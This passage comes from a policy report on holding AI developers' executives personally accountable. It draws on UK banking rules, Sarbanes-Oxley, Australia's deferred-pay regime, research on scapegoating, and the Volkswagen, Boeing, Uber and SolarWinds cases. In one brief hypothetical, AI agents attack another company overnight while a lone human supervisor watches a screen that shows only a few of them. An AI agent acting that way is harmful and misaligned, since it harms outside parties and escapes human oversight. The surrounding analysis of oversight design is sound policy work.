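Most of these cases involved dishonesty, concealment or the treatment of a whistleblower. Only the cases against Abarca, Hunter and Kanizi were mainly about neglect of a business responsibility, the kind of case an AI risk owner would most likely face. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) concludes from the two Vector cases that a manager who doesn't understand their own statement of responsibilities is still accountable for what it contains.

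The count leaves out disputed cases and open investigations. The FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose information, but he has taken the decision to a tribunal (Mondaq, *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*). Macfarlanes, which expected more fines within two years, found that the FCA had 47 investigations open against senior managers in April 2022. Evidently most of those investigations did not quickly lead to a fine.

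The PRA would reply that fines are a poor measure because the regime works mainly through everyday supervision. Sam Woods, its chief executive, said in 2018 that when the PRA set a priority it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". After important meetings, supervisors increasingly write to ask the bank which manager will fix each problem. This could change conduct a great deal even if no one is fined, although the threat would presumably fade if managers came to believe they would never be punished.

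The FCA seems to think its fines are too low. Tribunals have forced it to reduce several, including Staley's second fine, originally £1.8 million. In June 2026 it proposed changes that would allow higher fines on individuals (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*).

### Signing the accounts in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a possible model for AI safety statements, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Researchers have studied this requirement more closely than they have the British regime, partly because accounts and share prices give them figures to compare.

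In the summer of 2002, shortly before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no measurable effect on share prices, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies, 42 of them, and found that their shares rose around the time of certification. One explanation is that a bank's accounts are especially hard for outsiders to judge, so a personal guarantee is worth more. An AI developer's safety work is also hard to judge from outside, though this is only an analogy.

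Share prices reflect what investors believed, so they are only indirect evidence of how executives behaved. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied behaviour more directly. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers would pay their bills. But they did more to inflate them through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts just before the end of a quarter. The act also tightened audits, and Enron's collapse had alarmed executives, so the study can't isolate the effect of making executives certify the accounts. It does suggest that executives switch to methods the rule doesn't cover. An AI executive who had to certify that the company had completed its tests might respond by approving narrower tests.

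It can also be hard to punish an executive for certifying false accounts. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

### Australia's use of deferred pay

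Australia relies more on pay rules and bans than on personal fines. Its Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. It replaced a similar regime for banks that began in 2018. Executives have duties much like the British ones, including taking reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law.

The company must generally hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, unless the amount is small. If the executive breaches their duties, the company must reduce that pay, and it breaks the law itself if it doesn't. The regulators can also disqualify the executive.

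In 2020 the Australian government proposed fines of up to A$1.05 million for executives who breached their duties, but the act Parliament passed in 2023 does not include them. An executive can still face a civil penalty for helping the company break the act or for being knowingly involved. An executive in Abarca's position who was only careless would risk their bonus and their career, but not a fine.

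Cutting deferred pay would work quite well as a sanction for salaried AI managers, because the company still holds the money when the breach comes to light. The cut is compulsory, so it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to punish a profitable breach. It would hardly affect a founder who takes no bonus and whose wealth is in shares.

### Paperwork, caution and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

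Half the firms in the PRA's survey said that the British regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Bank regulation is partly meant to make banks more cautious, but some firms blamed uncertainty about how much they had to document, and caution of that kind has no protective benefit. UK Finance's *SMCR*, the banking trade body's summary of its own survey, also reports that senior managers clearly understood what they were accountable for, but that some respondents complained of complexity and too much attention to recording decisions.

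Recruitment suffered less than people had feared. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made senior roles hard to fill. The roles that were hard to fill included head of operations and chief risk officer, which carry very broad responsibilities. Some firms also had trouble attracting technology specialists from outside finance, though they were in high demand anyway. AI developers would recruit from much the same group of specialists.

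The heaviest complaints are about certifying a lower tier of staff. Firms must certify each year that employees who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms said this meant thousands of assessments, and that several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A minority defended certification, saying it spreads a sense of accountability below the top level.

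The government began consulting on reform in July 2025, and both the government and the regulators now aim to halve the regime's burden. The first changes took effect in April 2026. On 22 October the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports an expected saving of about £2 billion over ten years, with around 43% fewer applications for PRA approval. Parliament had not yet passed the bill that some of the changes depend on.

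National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) notes that the regulators recognise a lighter burden may bring more risk. Chairs of risk committees and heads of internal audit would be among those who no longer need approval. These people check on the executives, so a firm that wants weak oversight would find it easier to appoint someone pliable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* also worry about unsuitable appointments.

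Neither the government nor the regulators propose to end senior managers' personal accountability, and firms have not pressed them to. This may be because executives find clear responsibilities useful, or because they know that individuals are rarely fined.

### The Mills Review

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, of how AI could change the sector by 2030. Mills drew on responses from firms, consumer groups and technology companies, and on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

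Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes Mills's conclusion that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound", which covers the senior managers rules. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model. But Mills's finding that the model still works well applies only to less autonomous uses of AI, and he recommended that the FCA clarify how the rules apply once decisions are spread across several systems.

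It is hard to decide what counts as a reasonable step. A manager can check a sample of the loans that staff approve with help from software. But if AI agents move customers' money all day without asking for approval, a single check before launch is weak evidence of how the system will behave six months later. Mills therefore wants firms to show good outcomes through continuous monitoring.

His review is about financial firms that use AI, and the regime does not cover the companies that develop the models. It could still put pressure on developers. After the TSB case, a bank executive who buys a model and accepts the developer's letter saying it is safe is taking a personal risk, and so has good reason to ask for the test results.

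### What AI developers could take from banking

The reasonable-steps test would work fairly well in the hospital example. For the head of product, reasonable steps might have included repeating the tests, answering the chief risk officer's memo and showing it to the board committee. A head of product who did all this and still misjudged the danger would have a good defence. One who told the board that the model was ready without mentioning the memo would be in a worse position than Abarca. He passed on a supplier's optimism, while the head of product would have hidden a known weakness.

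A written attestation before each major release would also be easy to copy for AI. The TSB case suggests attaching the evidence to it, so the board can see any unfinished tests for itself.

Other parts of the regime depend on banks needing a licence to operate, which lets regulators vet managers before they start and keep a banned person out of the whole industry. The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to have a licence, and the AI Office can't veto a new head of research. Lawmakers could still allow fines after a breach, but vetting and industry-wide bans would need a list of covered companies and a power to stop them from operating.

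Banks also have permanent supervisors, who know the managers and can ask them about a problem long before it becomes a breach. If the PRA is right that its regime works mostly in this way, a law that copied the statements of responsibility and the fines but not the supervisors would lose much of the benefit. The European Union could probably afford such supervisors, because so few AI providers have duties for systemic risk.

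Standards for judging an executive's conduct are less established in AI than in banking. The PRA could measure Abarca against detailed outsourcing rules and the practice of technology chiefs at other banks. People agree much less on how long to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, or how strong its safeguards must be. A regulator that tried to punish an AI executive for choosing the wrong test might well lose, and executives who feared such a case might document everything they do but avoid making decisions. Until standards settle, regulators would be safer bringing cases about steps that anyone can check, such as finishing the required assessment, answering a written warning and telling the board the truth.

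## Do named duties push blame onto middle managers?

The regulators who fined TSB's chief information officer announced no fine for its chief executive. That may have been fair, because the information officer had personally given the board a faulty assurance. But the case illustrates a general worry about responsibility duties. A company could use them to assign blame in advance to someone with little power to prevent the failure.

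Scapegoating means blaming a person for a failure that others, usually more senior, caused or could have prevented. It is easy to confuse with justly punishing a junior wrongdoer. An engineer who knowingly falsifies a safety test deserves some punishment even if the director who demanded the result escapes. The director's escape is unjust, but letting the engineer off as well would not fix it. It would be scapegoating, however, to punish an engineer for a release after they ran an honest test with too little time and had no power to delay the release.

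### How blame moves down

Suppose the head of product in the hospital example has delegated the model's safeguards to the manager of a small team. The manager asks for six weeks of testing and four more engineers. The head of product, who controls the budget and the release date, allows one week and no extra engineers. The manager runs the tests that fit into a week and signs a truthful report that the safeguards passed them.

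After the attack, investigators find the manager's signature on the test report. They find no record that the manager asked for six weeks, because the request came up in a meeting where nobody took minutes. The head of product can truthfully say that they relied on the person responsible for the tests. The chief risk officer's memo still counts against the head of product, but in many companies nobody would have written such a memo.

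A prosecutor would also find the manager easier to convict. The case against the manager needs the report and an expert who thinks the tests were inadequate. The case against the head of product depends on what that person knew and decided, and most of the evidence is in conversations that the participants remember differently.

A company may steer prosecutors toward lower-ranking employees and away from senior executives. American prosecutors are more lenient with companies that identify the employees involved, and lawyers hired by the company usually investigate. Unless an independent committee of the board hires those lawyers, they may report to the executives with the most to lose from a thorough investigation.

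For now, the manager of an AI team would mostly risk dismissal or a lost bonus, since Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't provide for fines on individuals. If an offence like Italy's Article 437-bis applied, the manager could go to prison.

Confusion about who was responsible is partly a choice, because a company that wants to know can generally find out. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) draws on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at 50 multinational companies. He concluded from his research on drug companies that they kept two kinds of records, one to allocate guilt internally and the other to obscure it from outsiders.

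Some executives really are ignorant, though, because their staff filter out bad news. Allied Chemical made the pesticide Kepone, but its chief executive did not know what Kepone was until a scandal broke over a factory that had polluted Virginia's James River with it. A chart that assigns every risk to someone several levels down could make such ignorance more common.

### The cascade in the Code of Practice

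The Code of Practice leaves some room to push blame onto middle managers. Under Measure 8.1, responsibility passes from executives to operational managers, with no limit on the number of levels. The code does not require the person at the lowest level to have the power to delay a release, and it does not expressly make executives answer for what they delegate.

Its rules on incidents could also draw attention to the bottom of the cascade. Samwald and colleagues define the root cause analysis of a serious incident in largely technical terms, covering what the model produced, which inputs led to it and which safeguards failed. The developer in the example could meet that definition by describing the weak safeguard, without mentioning who cut the testing from six weeks to one.

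Other parts of the code make scapegoating harder. Because the owner of a risk must be an executive, a developer can't leave ownership with the team manager alone. The code also calls the delegated duties "lower-level responsibilities", which suggests that the executive keeps the main one. In the example, if someone had recorded the request for four engineers, the company's refusal would be evidence that it had neglected Measure 8.2, which covers resources for people with assigned responsibilities.

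The people nearest the top are the best protected. The management body only has to oversee how the company allocates resources, and it may learn what the team needs from the same head of product who refused to provide it. The code lists openly challenging decisions and acting properly on internal reports as examples of a healthy risk culture, not as separate requirements.

### Vice-presidents, chip makers and pilots

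The best-known evidence that companies choose scapegoats in advance comes from the drug industry. For *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Braithwaite (1984) interviewed 131 executives in five countries. Two of the Americans told him that they were the "vice-president responsible for going to jail". They were to go to prison if a court convicted their company and wanted to jail someone. Braithwaite thought such a person might win the promotion by accepting this risk, and later move to a safer post as a reward.

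Two interviews out of 131 can't show how common the practice was, and the title may have been partly a joke. A vice-president is also not a middle manager, and one who takes the job for the pay is hardly an innocent victim. But the arrangement would defeat the purpose of personal punishment, because the people making the dangerous decisions would have paid someone else to face prison for them. American drug executives had particular reason to consider such an arrangement, since the responsible corporate officer doctrine applied to their industry.

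Advance naming need not work this way. Braithwaite and Fisse (1985), in *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime*, interviewed 30 executives at six large Japanese companies, along with civil servants who regulated business. They described four ways in which companies assign blame:

- The head of the company takes responsibility whether or not they were at fault.
- The senior person at the site of the wrongdoing takes it.
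- It falls on someone whom the company identified beforehand as accountable for that kind of act.
- The company looks for whoever was most at fault.

Measure 8.1 is closest to the third. Braithwaite and Fisse warn that all four can be unjust and ineffective when a group made the decision. This is a problem for AI releases, which researchers, product managers, lawyers and the chief executive may decide on together.

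*Power and Managerial Dismissal* (Boeker, 1992) provides more systematic evidence. Boeker followed 67 semiconductor producers over 22 years to see who lost their jobs when a company performed badly. Powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs, and their companies were more likely to replace the managers who reported to them. Weaker chief executives were more likely to be dismissed.

Boeker's finding is worrying for AI companies whose founders control most of the votes, because such founders are among the hardest chief executives to remove. But Boeker studied dismissals after poor business results, not after crimes or accidents, and some of the dismissed managers may have deserved to go. They also worked directly under the chief executive, so they were not middle managers. *You're Taking the Fall*, a 2012 conference paper, notes that earlier research on scapegoating had looked only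 at people inside the organisation, who were usually executives. The research therefore provides little evidence on whether companies scapegoat middle managers.

Sometimes the chief executive takes the blame. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* examined how investors reacted when companies replaced their chief executive after being caught misrepresenting their finances. It found that companies could manage the reaction either by making the departing chief executive a scapegoat or by signalling real change, but that mixing the two worked less well. So a board that can dismiss its chief executive may have a financial reason to do it.

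The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied people much lower down the organisation, those who operate automated systems. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Elish argues that accounts focusing on the pilots' mistakes neglected how automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand.

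Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how people explained them, so she shows how such blame can arise but not how often. Her idea applies easily to AI agents. A developer could put one employee in charge of stopping 1,000 agents if they misbehave, but provide a screen that shows only a few. If the agents attacked another company overnight, the developer could truthfully say that a human had been responsible for supervising them.

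### Volkswagen and Boeing

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. The following month the head of its American business blamed "a couple of software engineers" in testimony to Congress. Prosecutors eventually charged people at every level up to the chief executive.

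Boeing's case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the software. The agreement also stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors charged one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner.

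| Company | Person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | James Liang, engineer | Pleaded guilty in the US; 40 months in prison |
| Volkswagen | Oliver Schmidt, manager of a US environmental office | Pleaded guilty in the US; seven years in prison |
| Volkswagen | Head of diesel development | Convicted in Germany in 2025, subject to appeal; four and a half years in prison |
| Volkswagen | Development chief of the VW brand | Convicted in the same trial, subject to appeal; 15 months, suspended |
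| Audi (Volkswagen group) | Rupert Stadler, chief executive | Confessed in Germany in 2023; 21 months, suspended, and EUR 1.1 million |
| Volkswagen | Martin Winterkorn, chief executive | Denies wrongdoing; German trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health |
| Boeing | Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Acquitted in 2022 |
| Boeing | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | No criminal charge; paid $1 million to settle a civil case about misleading investors |

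The Volkswagen engineer and managers received harsher sentences than the executives above them, as the theory of downward blame would predict. But Liang, the engineer, admitted helping to develop the software, and Schmidt, one of the managers, admitted misleading regulators, so neither was innocent. Schmidt told the judge that he felt misused by the company because managers and an in-house lawyer had approved the script he followed. If they did, they deserved punishment too, but Schmidt still chose to deceive regulators.

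Part of the difference comes from where the defendants were. American prosecutors also charged Winterkorn and several other senior people, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Liang worked in California, and the authorities arrested Schmidt at an airport in Florida. Stadler's sentence may also have been lighter because he admitted to a different offence, letting sales continue after the scandal broke rather than creating the software.

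Forkner looks more like a scapegoat. He did not design the flight-control software. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change to it, and the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. A congressional investigation had blamed cost pressure, faulty engineering assumptions and poor government oversight. The acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove that Forkner committed a crime, not that someone more senior did.

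In both prosecutions, written messages helped build the case against people close to the technical work. Forkner had told a colleague in a chat that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Senior executives often leave less such evidence because they hear summaries and give general instructions.

These famous cases can't show how often blame shifts to subordinates, because they attract attention partly for seeming unfair, and nobody counts the failures in which a company quietly disciplined the right person. Neither company was under a duty like Measure 8.1, so the cases also can't show whether such a duty reduces or increases scapegoating. A proper test would compare similar failures at companies with and without named owners and see who was punished. UVA Darden describes a working paper by Justin Hopkins that challenges the common belief that financial criminals are punished lightly. This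 is a reason not to assume that executives always escape serious punishment, but it leaves open whether their subordinates are treated more harshly.

### Uber's and SolarWinds' security officers

A chief security officer often has a broad duty to prevent attacks but can't make other departments fix their software. Two American cases alarmed security officers for different reasons.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when hackers took data on about 57 million users and drivers in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The company did not tell the Commission. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and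 the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Sullivan was punished for concealing the breach, so his case is a poor example of an officer blamed for a failure he couldn't prevent. But Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, and at the sentencing the judge questioned why prosecutors had not charged him. The jury could have been right to convict Sullivan even though prosecutors left out someone more powerful.

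Tim Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 the company discovered that hackers linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers may have installed. Three years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and Brown, claiming that they had misled investors about the company's security. Brown was the only executive it sued. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025.

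The complaint against Brown relied partly on his own internal presentations, including one that described the company as in "a very vulnerable state". The regulator claimed that he had warned colleagues about weaknesses while helping to promote a public statement that the company's security was good. It was not suing him for giving the warning, but a security officer who read about the case might still reasonably decide to write fewer warnings.

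### What blame does to candour

An engineer at an AI developer discovers that she accidentally switched off the monitoring during a test of an agent. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out and she will lose her job, which would cost her $200,000, so silence costs her $20,000 on average. If she reports the mistake, the company will certainly withhold her $50,000 bonus. Anyone who weighs only the money will stay silent, and the company won't learn that its monitoring is easy to switch off.

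The company could make concealment more expensive. If an engineer lost $600,000 when her silence was discovered, staying silent would cost her $60,000 on average, slightly more than reporting. But few engineers can lose that much, and the company can't take more from her than her pay and her job. It would be simpler to stop punishing honest reports.

In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they made it or a colleague mentioned them in it. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learned about only from a report.

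The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently needed. National criminal law still applies, so a reporter could be prosecuted. A similar rule for AI would let the engineer who switched off the monitoring by accident keep her bonus, but it wouldn't protect an executive who ordered it off to save time.

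Denmark introduced a confidential reporting system for air traffic controllers in 2001 that protected people who reported honest mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an industry guide. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but the new law also made it an offence not to report, so protection does not explain all of it. The figures also count reports rather than accidents, so they don't show how much safer flying became.

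Evidence from hospitals suggests that a low number of reported errors can be a bad sign. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight units and found that those with better-rated leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors. One likely reason is that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. With only eight units, this is suggestive at best, but an AI regulator should still be wary of treating a developer with few reported incidents as the safest.

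Under a simpler arrangement in American mines, designated miners inspected the mine before each shift and recorded any hazards and violations. Braithwaite found that government inspectors read these records, penalised violations that still existed and ignored those the company had fixed. The miners regularly recorded serious violations, though they probably didn't report everything.

AI developers have weaker arrangements. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reassures the company but does little for the engineer. Whistleblower laws protect employees who expose the company's conduct, but they don't guarantee leniency to those who report their own mistakes. California's SB 53, for example, protects employees who work on severe risks if they disclose certain dangers to the authorities or to people with power inside the company. It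 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel.

### Keeping the duty at executive level

A law could let executives delegate the work of managing a risk but not the responsibility for it. British bank managers must supervise the people they delegate to, and the American officer doctrine can make an executive answer for a subordinate's failure. In the hospital example, the head of product could no longer escape responsibility by saying they relied on the team manager, and would have to explain why one week of testing was enough.

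Supporters of naming go further and argue that it makes scapegoating harder. If nobody owns a risk, a company can blame whoever is most convenient after a disaster, as Volkswagen's American head did with the software engineers. If the company has already told the regulator that the head of product owns the risk, it can't easily claim afterwards that the manager of a small team did. Braithwaite argues that ordinary enforcement discourages companies from saying clearly who is accountable, because that person becomes a target for prosecutors. A legal duty to name someone requires companies to do so anyway.

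The argument is persuasive if the law decides which jobs carry the duty, but much weaker if the company can choose anyone, because the drug industry's vice-presidents had also accepted their role in advance. A developer could promote a compliant manager to "head of AI risk" while others keep making the real decisions. The Code of Practice partly prevents this by requiring risk owners to also run the activity that creates the risk. A regulator could also check whether the named person attends the meetings that decide on releases and has ever delayed a release.

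### Matching authority and budget to the duty

A manager who is responsible for the safeguards should be able to get the staff and computing power to test them, and to stop a release until the tests are done. This addresses the team manager's problem in the hospital example. If someone refuses those resources in writing, responsibility should also shift to that person.

Braithwaite expected that if companies lost direct control over their compliance staff, executives would try to control them through the budget instead. If executives lost control of the budget too, they could refuse travel requests, assign bad offices or reshuffle the staff. He suggested letting a superior in the compliance department, rather than the head of the business unit, decide on the hiring, dismissal and bonuses of compliance staff. A company might also have to tell the regulator when it dismissed a head of compliance,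 and explain why.

Braithwaite was more optimistic than this list suggests. He had seen many drug companies where independent compliance groups often won arguments against executives who put profit ahead of safety, and he thought that even a chief executive can't risk antagonising every department. That may be less true of a founder who controls the votes and whose staff own valuable company shares.

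Illinois's outside auditors could check whether risk owners have the power to carry out their duties by comparing what the owners asked for over a year with what they received. These managers might respond by asking for twice what they need, so that any refusal protects them from blame, and the auditors would have to judge which requests were reasonable.

### Recording objections and who overruled them

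In some of the American drug companies that Braithwaite studied, the quality control director signed a decision on every batch. Only the company's president could overrule it, and only in writing. Presidents had little reason to do so, because destroying one batch was a minor matter to them, but a signed order to sell a batch that later injured people could ruin them.

This would work less well for AI. A major model is worth far more to its developer than a batch of pills is to a drug company, and the chief executive may want the release more than anyone. A signature would still show who made the decision, but it might not change what they decide.

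Braithwaite therefore proposed a stronger rule, under which the head of compliance would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled them. In the hospital example, the AI Office would have learned of the dispute before the attack instead of during an investigation. But the rule would have a serious drawback, because a head of compliance who failed to report would commit a crime. A measure meant to expose senior executives would then create a new person to blame just below them. A chief executive could also press the head of compliance not to object formally, and there would then be no overruling to report.

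People who expect regulators to read their objections may also write less frankly. When the American drug regulator required laboratories to set up quality assurance units in the late 1970s, companies argued that the units would turn into public relations departments if inspectors read their findings. The regulator agreed not to ask for the findings routinely. As a compromise, Braithwaite proposed keeping internal reports confidential as long as management acted on them, and sending the regulator only those that management ignored.

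Some staff might instead object to everything. A head of product who receives 200 warnings before each release will struggle to find the three that matter, and each sender can later say they gave notice. It would help to require objectors to state what should change and by when, and to require a reply only to objections that the chief risk officer considers serious. The chief risk officer would then be responsible for that choice.

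### Protecting honest reports without excusing the people in charge

A rule modelled on Regulation 376/2014 would encourage people to speak up when they fear blame for honest mistakes. It would have to protect them from their employers as well as the state, because AI companies are currently more likely than prosecutors to punish an engineer.

Companies could get round such protection by classifying an ordinary mistake as gross negligence. The executive who refused to allow six weeks of tests might make this accusation against the team manager who ran one. An outside body could decide disputed cases, as long as it had enough technical knowledge to tell a bad decision from an impossible assignment. Executives might also rush to report a deliberate decision as an accident, so the protection should cover the mistake itself and not every decision mentioned in the report.

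### Court-supervised investigations

Companies can't be trusted to say who was at fault, even when they know. Fisse and Braithwaite (1993), in *Corporations, Crime, and Accountability*, wanted courts to draw on that knowledge by supervising companies' internal investigations. Once a court had established that a company committed the prohibited act, it could have the company investigate, identify everyone responsible and report what discipline and reforms it proposed. If the court found the report honest and adequate, the company could expect leniency. If it stonewalled or offered a scapegoat, it would face escalating penalties.

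Fisse and Braithwaite describe this as courts and companies working together, and one of their tests for the model is whether it controls scapegoating. Their model would give a company a reason to investigate senior managers as well as their subordinates. If its investigation into the hospital attack blamed only the team manager, the court would have grounds to ask who had set the testing budget.

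*Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) proposes that everyone responsible be held to account, including board members, business units and outside firms that helped, but mostly without criminal punishment. The team manager might have to explain what went wrong and help repair it, while the head of product might lose a bonus and the power to approve releases. A company could more easily tell the truth about what its staff did if doing so did not automatically send them to prison.

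The weakness of this approach is that the court may not recognise a false report. Company lawyers choose which files to collect and can prepare the witnesses, and a judge may not know enough about model testing to notice what is missing. The team manager would need their own lawyer, a chance to answer the draft report and access to the messages about the budget. An independent investigator chosen by the court would be harder to mislead than one chosen by the company, but slower and more expensive. The approach also applies only after a court has established a violation, which may take years, and the manager may have lost their job by then.

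The AI Office could borrow the idea without waiting for a court, by asking that the root cause analysis of a serious incident cover who decided on the release, what testing the responsible staff requested and what they received. A developer could still give misleading answers, but it would risk a fine if it did so in response to a formal request from the Commission. The team manager's unrecorded request for six weeks would then matter to the company as well as to the manager.
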